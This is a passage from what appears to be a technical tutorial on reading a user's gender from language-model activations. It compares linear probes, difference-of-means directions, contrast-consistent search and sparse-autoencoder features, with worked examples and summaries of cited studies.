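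The tests on names are more interesting because a classifier that counts words could not pass them. The researchers took the 50 most common first names for each sex in US census records and wrote 25 introductions for each, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". On Magistral, the probe separated the men's names from the women's with an AUROC of 0.989, and the other models gave similar results. A word-counting classifier trained on "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man" would have no basis for classifying "Connor". The link between the name and the gender has to come from the model, which moves the activation in a similar direction for a typical man's name and for a man who says he is one.

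This is far from the 0.717 that Van Koevering and Field got for names. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one is an AUROC and the other an accuracy, but the setups also differ in ways that should affect the results. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used larger models, read the last token instead of an average, and had users give their own names in a short message instead of asking for a sign-off at the end of a long request.

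Across 50 occupations, the probe's average output for each job was strongly correlated with the share of women in that job according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rank correlation was 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. A user who says "I'm a nurse" shifts the activations towards "woman", and jobs with a larger share of women generally shift them further. Guessing that a nurse is a woman is reasonable in general but wrong for every male nurse. A rank correlation measures only whether the jobs fall in the same order, so it doesn't show whether the probe's probabilities are sensible.

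OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers also looked there for the source of these associations. They sampled passages that mention each job and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing it. The share of women in a job's passages had a correlation of 0.80 with the probe's output. The researchers also added the gender direction to the model's activations and asked the model whether the user's first name was more likely to be Luna or Max. The answers shifted depending on how strongly they added the direction.

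All of these prompts are short and artificial, and each contains a strong cue. Attributes are much harder to read from ordinary conversations. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on about 34,500 real conversations whose participants had reported their own gender, age and other attributes. The probes used activations at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and no participant's conversations appeared in both the training and test data. With two classes of equal size, the best scores for any attribute were around 0.7 on macro F1, which is usually close to accuracy when classes are balanced. English proficiency had the highest score, so gender scored no higher than about 0.7.

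The probes probably did poorly because the chats contain little evidence of gender. Participants rarely mentioned their gender, and Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, scored only 0.59 when asked to guess it from the text, compared with 0.50 for always choosing the most common answer. The evidence available to a probe may be mostly the topic. In one of the two datasets, women talked more about recipes and travel, and men more about machine learning and sports. An auditor who trains a probe on stated gender and then monitors real chats should expect many readings near the middle, and should be suspicious of a probe that gives extreme readings for everyone.

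### When a linear probe is not enough

A linear probe can't read whether two attributes match if the model only represents each attribute separately, along its own direction. For example, suppose the attributes are the user's gender and the nurse's gender, and the label is whether they match. The four cases are the corners of a square, and opposite corners share a label, so no straight line separates the two labels.

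A small neural network can solve this. A typical nonlinear probe, such as the one in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), computes 128 weighted sums of the activation, sets the negative ones to zero, and applies logistic regression to the result. For activations of 3,584 numbers, it has about 459,000 weights, compared with 3,584 for a linear probe, so it can fit random labels even more easily.

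A good score from a nonlinear probe is also harder to interpret, because the probe might have worked out whether the two genders match from two separate facts, without the model ever computing the match. A nonlinear probe also has no single direction that a researcher can project onto, compare with other directions, or add to the activations.

A better label can remove the need for a nonlinear probe. In the Othello model, linear probes did poorly on the color of a piece but almost perfectly on whose piece it was. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a nonlinear probe reached 89% on color. Color needed a nonlinear probe because it depends on both ownership and whose turn it is, the same kind of combination as whether two genders match.

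Linear probes seem to miss little information about gender. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried a nonlinear probe on OLMo, where their linear probes were weakest, and found no significant improvement. Across the 36 combinations of model and dataset that Gao and colleagues tested, the tuned linear probe averaged 86.6% at its best layer, and a more elaborate nonlinear method averaged 86.4%. A nonlinear probe is still worth training once as a check. If it does much better than the linear one, the label may combine two simpler attributes, and a good first step is to probe for each separately.

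## Computing a direction from contrasting texts

A researcher can compute a direction with averages and subtractions instead of training a probe. This works best with texts that differ in gender and little else.

### Building the pairs

The simplest contrast pair is two versions of a sentence that differ only in their gendered words, such as "The nurse finished her shift" and "The nurse finished his shift." Both have the same topic, length and style, so these mostly cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. The activations have to come from "her" and "his" or a later token, because the texts are identical before that point and the difference is zero.

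Swapping words from a list is easy to get wrong. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her shift" but to "him" in "the doctor called her". Swapping the pronoun in "She is pregnant" changes the gender but also makes the sentence unusual. Replacing "Mary" with "John" changes more than the gender, as it did with word vectors.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, built pairs on a larger scale. For each word in nine gendered pairs, they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences and made a second version of each with the gendered words swapped. Both words of a pair appeared in the same 6,000 contexts, so their average activations could not differ merely because Wikipedia describes women and men in different settings. They took the word pairs from the 2016 study of word vectors but left out "Mary" and "John" because they wanted to test the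 direction on first names.

### The difference of means

Let m_w be the average activation of the women's texts and m_m the average of the men's. The direction is

v = m_w − m_m

and the readout for a new activation x is "woman" if

v · x > v · (m_w + m_m) / 2

The right-hand side is the projection of the midpoint between the two averages, so the rule selects whichever average is closer to x. The texts don't have to be paired, but matched pairs give a cleaner estimate of v because their shared content cancels.

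As with word vectors, a projection of zero is not a reliable cut-off. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) asked eight chat models which gender a sentence indicated, and compared each sentence's projection with the model's probability of answering female minus its probability of answering male. On Qwen-7B, some sentences that the model labeled male had projections on the female side of zero.

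A midpoint cut-off might have fixed some of these errors, but it could not have raised the correlation between the projections and the model's answers, which was only 0.69. Cyberey and colleagues raised it to 0.88 by modifying the direction. They subtracted the average activation of neutral prompts, where the two probabilities differed by at most 0.05, and gave more weight to prompts where the probabilities differed more. They then scaled the female and male averages to the same length before subtracting one from the other. The correlation rose in six of the eight models and stayed the same in the other two. This correlation measures agreement with the model's own answers, which may differ from the gender in the text.

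### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and there are equally many women's and men's texts. The activations average (1, 1) for women's texts and (−1, −1) for men's. Within each group, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with variance 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The second number therefore predicts gender much better. The first may also depend on something else, such as how formal the text is.

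The difference of means is (2, 2), which points the same way as (1, 1), and the midpoint is (0, 0). The readout therefore adds the two numbers and returns "woman" if the sum is positive. For women, the sum has an average of 2, a variance of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 and a standard deviation of 2.06. The average is 2 / 2.06 = 0.97 standard deviations above the cut-off, so the accuracy is Φ(0.97) = 83.4% for women and, by symmetry, for men.

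The best linear probe also takes the spread into account. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which here just means dividing each entry by its variance:

w = (2 / 4, 2 / 0.25) = (0.5, 8)

The logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities simplifies to 0.5x₁ + 8x₂, because both groups have the same covariance and the squared terms cancel. For women, this sum has an average of 8.5, a variance of 0.5² × 4 + 8² × 0.25 = 17 and a standard deviation of 4.12. The average is now 2.06 standard deviations above the cut-off, and the accuracy is 98.0%.

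The two methods classify a woman's text at (−1.5, 1.2) differently. Its coordinates sum to −0.3, so the difference of means labels it "man". The best probe gives −0.75 + 9.6 = 8.85, which is clearly "woman".

### The first principal component

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, popularized using it to read concepts from language models. They put each text into a template about the amount of some concept in it, take the activation at the last token, subtract one activation from the other within each pair of texts, normalize the differences and compute their first principal component. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. The component's sign is arbitrary, so some labels are still needed to decide which end means "woman".

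The order of subtraction matters because standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of its inputs. If every input is "woman minus man", that average is the gender direction, and subtracting it leaves only noise. Flipping the order in every second pair avoids this. In the worked example, perfectly matched pairs then alternate between (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the first component points along (1, 1), the same direction as the difference of means.

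Zou and colleagues also report that random pairs, made without looking at labels, often work well enough, but they would not in this example. The differences between random texts have a variance of 10 in the first number and 2.5 in the second, with a covariance of 2. Without the normalizing step, their first component is (1, 0.25), which leans towards the noisy first number because it varies most.

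| How to compute the direction | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | (1, 16) | 98.0% |
| Difference of means after standardizing each number | (1, 4) | 96.1% |
| Difference of means, or first component of matched pairs | (1, 1) | 83.4% |
| First component of random pairs | (1, 0.25) | 73.4% |

Standardizing works so well here because the two numbers vary independently within each group. It would help less if they were correlated, as the numbers in real activations generally are.

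An and colleagues used a principal component as their gender direction. It accounted for 32–42% of the variance among their nine pairs, depending on the model, compared with 11% if the variance were split evenly among components. Differences between randomly paired words in Llama 3.1 8B had no dominant component. On Mistral 7B the second component was also fairly large, which suggests the nine pairs differed in more than one consistent way.

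### When the simpler direction is still preferable

The best probe does better in the example because we know the covariance exactly. For activations of 3,584 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 6.4 million distinct entries, and a few hundred texts can't determine them. The difference of means needs only two averages. Logistic regression with a strong penalty gives nearly the same direction, because with groups of equal size, its weights become proportional to the difference of means of the standardized activations as λ grows.

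An and colleagues labeled 470 first names by the more common gender of their bearers and trained classifiers on 70% of them. One classifier received the whole activation and the other only its projection onto the gender direction. The projection classifier did better on OLMo 7B (80.6% against 76.6%) and Phi-3.5-mini (70.6% against 65.7%), about equally well on Llama, and worse on Mistral (67.8% against 74.0%). Classifiers that used random directions scored between 47% and 56%. So with about 330 training names, a direction computed from words like "she" and "he" can match or beat a probe trained on the names' whole activations, though not in every model.

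The difference of means can also work better than the best probe on new kinds of text. Suppose that the second number drops by 1 for everyone in the example, perhaps because the new texts are about a different topic. The best probe depends almost entirely on that number, so its accuracy falls from 98.0% to 77.4%. The difference of means falls only from 83.4% to 80.7%. If the first number drops by 1 instead, the best probe stays at 98.0% and the difference of means again falls to 80.7%. The difference of means is therefore less affected by a shift in the numbers that the best probe weights most heavily, but it is less accurate when no such shift occurs. A researcher with some of the new texts could also correct for the shift by moving the cut-off.

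The case is clearest for steering, where the aim is to change an activation. Adding (2, 2) to the average man's activation turns it into the average woman's. A step of the same length along the best probe's direction ends at about (−0.8, 1.8). The probe would confidently call this "woman", but few women's texts are near it. This is the earlier distinction between the vector that reads a property and the vector that stores it, which Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, also draw for contrast pairs. (The two also differ in what they leave behind when someone removes them, which a later section works out on the same example.)

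### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a direction without using labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced it to find out whether a model represents a statement as true, even when the model outputs the opposite. Both versions in a contrast pair have the same text, but the researcher adds opposite answers to them. For gender, one version might end with "The writer is a woman" and the other with "The writer is a man". One answer is right, but the researcher doesn't label which one.

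The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "woman" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "man" versions. A probe of the usual form, σ(θ · x + b), then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "woman" and p⁻ for "man". Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

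The first term, the consistency loss, pushes the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1, because the answers exclude each other. A probe that always outputs 0.5 satisfies this term perfectly. The second term, the confidence loss, is small only when one of the two probabilities is small, so it penalizes such a probe.

With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The researcher then averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get the final probability of "woman", which is 0.85 in the first case.

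Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05, so the method separates the texts into two groups but doesn't identify which group corresponds to women. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups and reported the better score, so no test score could fall below 50%. Across ten datasets, CCS was on average more accurate than the models' own answers, but much less accurate than logistic regression trained with labels.

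Later work changed the explanation for why CCS works. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of the two terms, on five datasets where the full method did well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. The consistency term was supposed to matter most, since it expresses what is special about truth. But the confidence term, besides ruling out the 0.5 solution, favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, and the contrast between the two answers is often one of them.

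A direct calculation can replace the training used in CCS. After the averages have been subtracted, the calculation finds the direction v of length one that makes the sum of (v · x⁺)(v · x⁻) over all pairs as negative as possible. Projections of 3 and −3 contribute −9 to the sum, while 0.1 and −0.1 contribute −0.01, so the direction must separate the two versions consistently and by a wide margin. The accuracy is similar to that of CCS, but the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. On one dataset, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starting points.

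### Pairs that differ in more than gender

The difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets of texts. If the women's texts are longer, more often about nursing, or signed with the same few names, the direction is partly a direction for length, nursing or those names. Testing the direction on texts with the same flaw will not reveal this, because those differences also help separate the test texts.

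Placebo pairs can test whether another attribute, such as length, affects the reading. They differ in that attribute but not in gender, as do a short and a long text by the same woman. If real pairs differ by 2.0 on average along the direction and placebo pairs by 0.6, length has a substantial effect on the reading. A similar test for names uses pairs with two different women's names.

The solution is to vary these attributes independently of gender, for example by using equal numbers of long and short texts for each gender. Length then cancels out in the difference of means. It can still affect the reading if the model's direction for length isn't perpendicular to its direction for gender. In that case a trained probe works better because it can learn to compensate for length.

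Sometimes no available pairs of texts differ only in gender. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs that differ in several unknown ways at once. They train a sparse autoencoder to explain the difference between each pair's activations with as few changes as possible. They prove that this recovers the separate concepts under several conditions. One is that, for any given concept, such as gender, every other concept changes in at least some of the pairs where that one stays fixed. If the name changes whenever the gender does, adding more such pairs cannot separate the two.

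On single-word gender pairs, the learned entries had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts, slightly above a linear probe's 0.87. On the online biographies, which are much messier, the correlation averaged 0.82 but varied widely between runs, while the probe, which had labels, reached 0.97.

### Methods that find the wrong contrast

Without labels, only the choice of texts ties the method to gender. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of a text can minimize the CCS loss. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for texts longer than 100 words, and the reverse for all others. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero even though the probe measures only length.

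The proof shows that such a probe exists, but it doesn't show that a linear probe can express it or that training would find it. The researchers did see similar results in experiments, though. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts, which asked whether a movie review was positive, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The principal component sorted the prompts by the added word rather than by sentiment, and so did CCS from many of its starting points.

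A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only have detected whether the answer repeated the word Alice had used. That would be just as much of a problem when reading gender. If a man pastes "The nurse finished her shift." into a chat, the most prominent difference between "The writer is a woman" and "The writer is a man" may be that only the first matches "her".

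The problem persists in newer models. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly all methods tracked the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true.

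Unbalanced data can also cause problems. If almost all the writers are men, "The writer is a man" is almost always true, and subtracting the average of each version removes much of the contrast between true and false. Canavan and colleagues did find that CCS and principal components got much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. But both methods did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong, which this explanation doesn't predict.

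Several defences help somewhat. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that the strongest contrast left after the usual subtraction may not be the desired one. It therefore sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes within each, so that a prominent unwanted attribute has less influence. Canavan and colleagues combined many unsupervised directions, and also trained CCS together with labels from an easier task. Both approaches sometimes improved the results, but neither did so reliably.

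The problem is easier to detect than to prevent. A researcher can add random words to the texts, as in the banana test, and see whether the readout tracks them. Another test is to reword the prompt, which shouldn't change a readout of the writer's gender much. Schouten and Bloem's check needs no new texts. Their calculation also ranks all the other directions by how strongly they separate the pairs, and one direction should separate them far more strongly than the rest. On a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two directions did. The first separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, as they found by reading the texts with the most extreme projections. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

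For gender, a few dozen labeled texts would reveal most of these failures, and a researcher who has them might as well compute a difference of means. CCS makes more sense for attributes that nobody can label, such as whether a model represents a disputed claim as true, but without labels a wrong direction is also much harder to notice.

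## Finding gender among sparse autoencoder features

Like contrast-consistent search, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, but it learns thousands of directions at once instead of one. Few researchers need to train their own, because Google DeepMind has released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, each with about 16,000 to a million features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

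An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, one for each feature:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here W is a matrix with one row of weights per feature, c is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature is active on a token if its strength there is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + b

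The vector vᵢ is the dictionary entry for feature i, and b is another list of biases. A feature's row in W and its vector vᵢ can point in different directions, because the row is used to read the feature and vᵢ is used to store it.

Training runs over activations from ordinary text and minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. With enough features, an SAE could reduce this error to zero using almost arbitrary vectors, so the second term penalizes nonzero strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. The vectors vᵢ have length one because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller. Many newer designs instead limit the number of active features directly.

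An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested a standard SAE with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. It accounted for 72% of the variance in the activations, with an average of 40 features active per token. A readout that uses only the features misses anything in the other 28%.

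A sparse autoencoder learns a gender feature only if that feature helps rebuild activations from few features, because nothing in the loss refers to gender. A gender feature plausibly does help, since gender is so common in text.

### From 16,000 features to a few

The quickest way to find gender features is to search their descriptions. The website Neuronpedia lists feature descriptions for many public SAEs. A language model writes each feature's description from the texts that activate it most strongly. A researcher can search for "women" or "she" and get candidate features without needing labeled texts.

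The descriptions can be wrong, though. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature in Gemma 2 9B that tracked Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". In a dataset about whether historical figures were male, the best single feature was described as "references to female individuals". It presumably works by being inactive for men, and a search for "male" could easily miss it.

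With labeled texts, a researcher can instead rank the features by class difference, which is the difference between a feature's mean strength in the two classes. This ranking has the same weakness as the difference of means. If more of the women's texts than the men's are about nursing, a nursing feature may come near the top.

A feature can be a good indicator of gender and still have little to do with a biased answer. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) ranked features in Gemma 2 9B by their correlation with gender, and also by how much switching each one off would change the model's answer. When they switched off the features that most influenced how the model sorted names by gender, its gender stereotypes about professions weakened by 6% and its accuracy on names rose by 0.75%.

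The last option is a k-sparse probe, which is a logistic regression on the strengths of only k features. With k = 1, it is a cut-off on a single feature. The researcher can take the k features from the ranking by class difference. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a probe on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and kept the k features with the largest weights. With a small k, the researcher can look up every feature the probe uses. The researcher must choose the features using only the training texts, because with 131,000 candidates and a few dozen texts, some features will separate the classes by luck.

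### Checking a candidate feature

A good description and a high rank are both reasons to test a feature further. The test should include texts on which a gender feature ought to be active and texts on which it ought not to be, chosen so that each failure points to a likely cause. For a feature that supposedly detects women, the list might start like this:

| Text | Should it be active? | If not as expected, the feature may |
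|---|---|---|
| "She finished the shift." | Yes | detect something else entirely |
| "Mary finished the shift." | Yes | respond only to pronouns |
| "Elle a terminé son service." | Yes | work only in English |
| "He is a nurse." | No | detect nursing or a stereotype |
| "The cable has a female connector." | No | respond to the word "female" |

A feature that works on English text may fail on French. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations the AUROC was 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase at all.

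The feature's recall is the share of texts about women on which it is active, and its precision is the share of its active texts that are about women. If it is active on 60 of 100 texts about women and 3 of 100 texts about men, its recall is 60% and its precision is 60/63, or 95%. Used as a simple on-off signal, it has an AUROC of only 0.785, because it can't rank the 40 texts about women that it misses above the texts about men. A researcher who looks only at the texts where the feature is active would probably think it excellent, because 60 of those 63 texts are about women.

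Chanin and colleagues measured precision and recall for features that detect a word's first letter, a task where the correct answer is always clear. Features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many. No SAE they tried did as well as a logistic regression on the raw activations.

### When "Lily" disappears from the female feature

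A general feature often has low recall because more specific features are active in its place on some words. Nabeshima's forum post *matryoshka sparse autoencoders* illustrates this with gender in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "her", "girl" and women's names. An SAE with 1,000 features had a nearly identical feature, but it was often inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. In a standard SAE with 25,000 features, the closest match was active only on variants of "she".

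Researchers call it splitting when one general feature breaks up into several specific ones, and absorption when the general feature survives but fails to activate in some cases where it should, such as at "Lily". Splitting is fairly easy to handle, since a k-sparse probe can combine the specific features. Chanin and colleagues detect it by raising k by one at a time and looking for a jump in the probe's score. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still looks right on nearly every text where it is active.

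The penalty on strengths causes absorption. Suppose a is the direction for "female" and b is the direction for whatever is specific to the name Lily, both of length one and at right angles. The activation is a for "she" and a + b for "Lily". An SAE with features a and b rebuilds "Lily" using both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with features a and (a + b)/√2 needs only the second feature, at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both SAEs rebuild the activations perfectly, so the second has the lower loss, even though its "female" feature is inactive on "Lily".

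The encoder can leave the female feature inactive on "Lily" just by taking the activation's dot product with a − b instead of a, which gives 1 for "she" and 0 for "Lily". The activation still contains the gender information, because its dot product with a is 1 for both words. A linear probe on the activation can therefore classify "Lily" correctly where the SAE feature fails.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature always implies another, as "Lily" implies "female", and they found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption with a loss that adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first 2,048 features, only the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. An early "female" feature then has to fire on "Lily" too, because the smaller sets may not include a feature for that name.

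In Bussmann and colleagues' first-letter tests, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard one, both with 40 active features per token. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train and its reconstruction was slightly worse. In the model of children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept a general female feature, whose strengths correlated at 0.98 with those of the original.

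A small SAE would avoid many of the holes, but *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that small SAEs mix correlated features. The paper suggests that this may be a core reason why SAEs do worse than methods trained with labels. Being a woman and being a nurse are correlated in most text, so a small SAE may well mix them.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Probes might still work better on SAE features than on raw activations. A probe on 16 meaningful features is less able to learn accidental patterns than a probe on 3,584 raw activation values, so it might need fewer examples and generalize better to new kinds of text.

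Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no datasets, on subjects such as grammar, news headlines and historical figures. They read the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The five ordinary methods were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

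For each dataset, the study picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, first choosing only among ordinary methods and then with SAE probes added. This measures what a researcher would gain from having SAE probes available. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

The researchers had expected SAE probes to do better in four difficult settings. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, flipped up to half of the training labels, and changed the test texts in eight datasets, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. With flipped labels or changed texts, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with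 logistic regression. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of the four settings, and they often did worse on the changed texts.

When they counted wins one dataset at a time, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on just 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probe could use each feature's maximum over all the tokens while the ordinary probes still read only the last one. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also draw on the whole text, through learned weights on the tokens. (These percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so a few datasets could change them a lot.)

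A similar imbalance affects some of the positive results. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) added up each feature's strength over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Classifiers using these yes-or-no values did better than probes at tasks such as detecting toxic text, but the probes used only the last token's activation. The SAE classifiers also beat a word-counting method that used the whole text, so the imbalance may not explain their whole advantage.

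In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published another unfavorable study, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect whether a user wanted to do harm, even when the request contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and included jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

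An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. About 20 features together fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Further training of the SAE on chats closed only about half the gap.

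Some of the loss comes from imperfect reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x, its AUROC was only 0.002 lower on similar prompts but 0.048 lower on shifted ones. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on the shifted prompts. After these and other disappointing results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

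Sam Marks, who led the biography study discussed below, objected in a comment on the post that we can learn little about SAEs from such experiments. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalize better, because nobody has shown that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. The DeepMind researchers replied that a large gap still suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide some support for this reply in *SynthSAEBench*. They trained SAEs on artificial activations made from known linear features, and these SAEs also produced poor probes, so the SAEs seem to be at least partly at fault.

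Gender is probably an easier case than harmful intent, which is vague and may combine many concepts. Smith and colleagues note that SAE probes did better in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests when one feature closely matched the label. (A later section gives SAE scores on concealed gender and in AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.)

The best-known result in the other direction comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), a company's report on its own work. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agent. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train its probes only on synthetic messages. On real messages, probes on SAE features found considerably more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

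However, a smaller text classifier fine-tuned for the task found as many items as the SAE probes by a strict measure and more by a looser one. Ordinary probes also did better when all the data were in English. Goodfire suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because it classified single tokens, used much Japanese text, and trained an SAE with only 32,768 features, whose features should split less. These guesses are reasonable, but they also mean the result may not apply to reading gender from whole English texts.

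### Noticing what nobody labeled

SAEs have done better at finding patterns that nobody was looking for. While ranking features, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, and they doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a period.

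Listing the top 20 features for gender may be worthwhile even if the final readout is a linear probe. If features for recipes or for one name are near the top, the dataset probably needs work. An ordinary probe can also be used for this check. Kantamneni and colleagues ran theirs over millions of tokens of general text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were also punctuation. But a probe combines everything it has learned into one score, while an SAE lists the clues separately.

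### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The most cited use of SAE features on gender is repairing a classifier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses. They used online biographies from *Bias in Bios* and activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier had no way to learn that it should use profession rather than gender.

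The researchers then identified the 67 SAE features that most affected the classifier's answers. They read texts that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, many because they responded to gender. They switched off those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They call the method SHIFT.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
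|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time. The repaired classifier came close to that, and after retraining on the same one-sided data it was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data. The researchers made the repair without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

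A simpler method works about as well and doesn't need an SAE. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a forum post, describes deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." from the biographies before training. With activations from layer 1, the resulting classifier was 93.7% accurate overall and 89.2% accurate on the worst group. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was 86.5%. The post also shows that 10 of the 55 features, all from the very start of the model, account for most of SHIFT's improvement. Switching off only those gave 85.6% accuracy. At that point the model has processed only single words, so SHIFT may have been little more than a laborious way of deleting "she" and "he".

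Marks accepted that the task was easier than it had seemed, and that this made him less confident SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still thinks the approach has the rare advantage of being able to remove a known bias when no labeled data separate the bias from the real task. Deleting words can also do this for gender, but there is no list of words to delete for a bias like telling people what they want to hear.

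The repair later became a standard test for SAEs in the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025), where it is called spurious correlation removal. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the score as the share of the lost accuracy that switching off features recovers. For the figures above, before retraining, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The benchmark replaces the human judge by training a probe on the gender labels and switching off the features that contribute most to that probe. This makes the test easy to run, but it requires the labels that SHIFT was meant to do without. The test is also narrow, since it uses only two datasets, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

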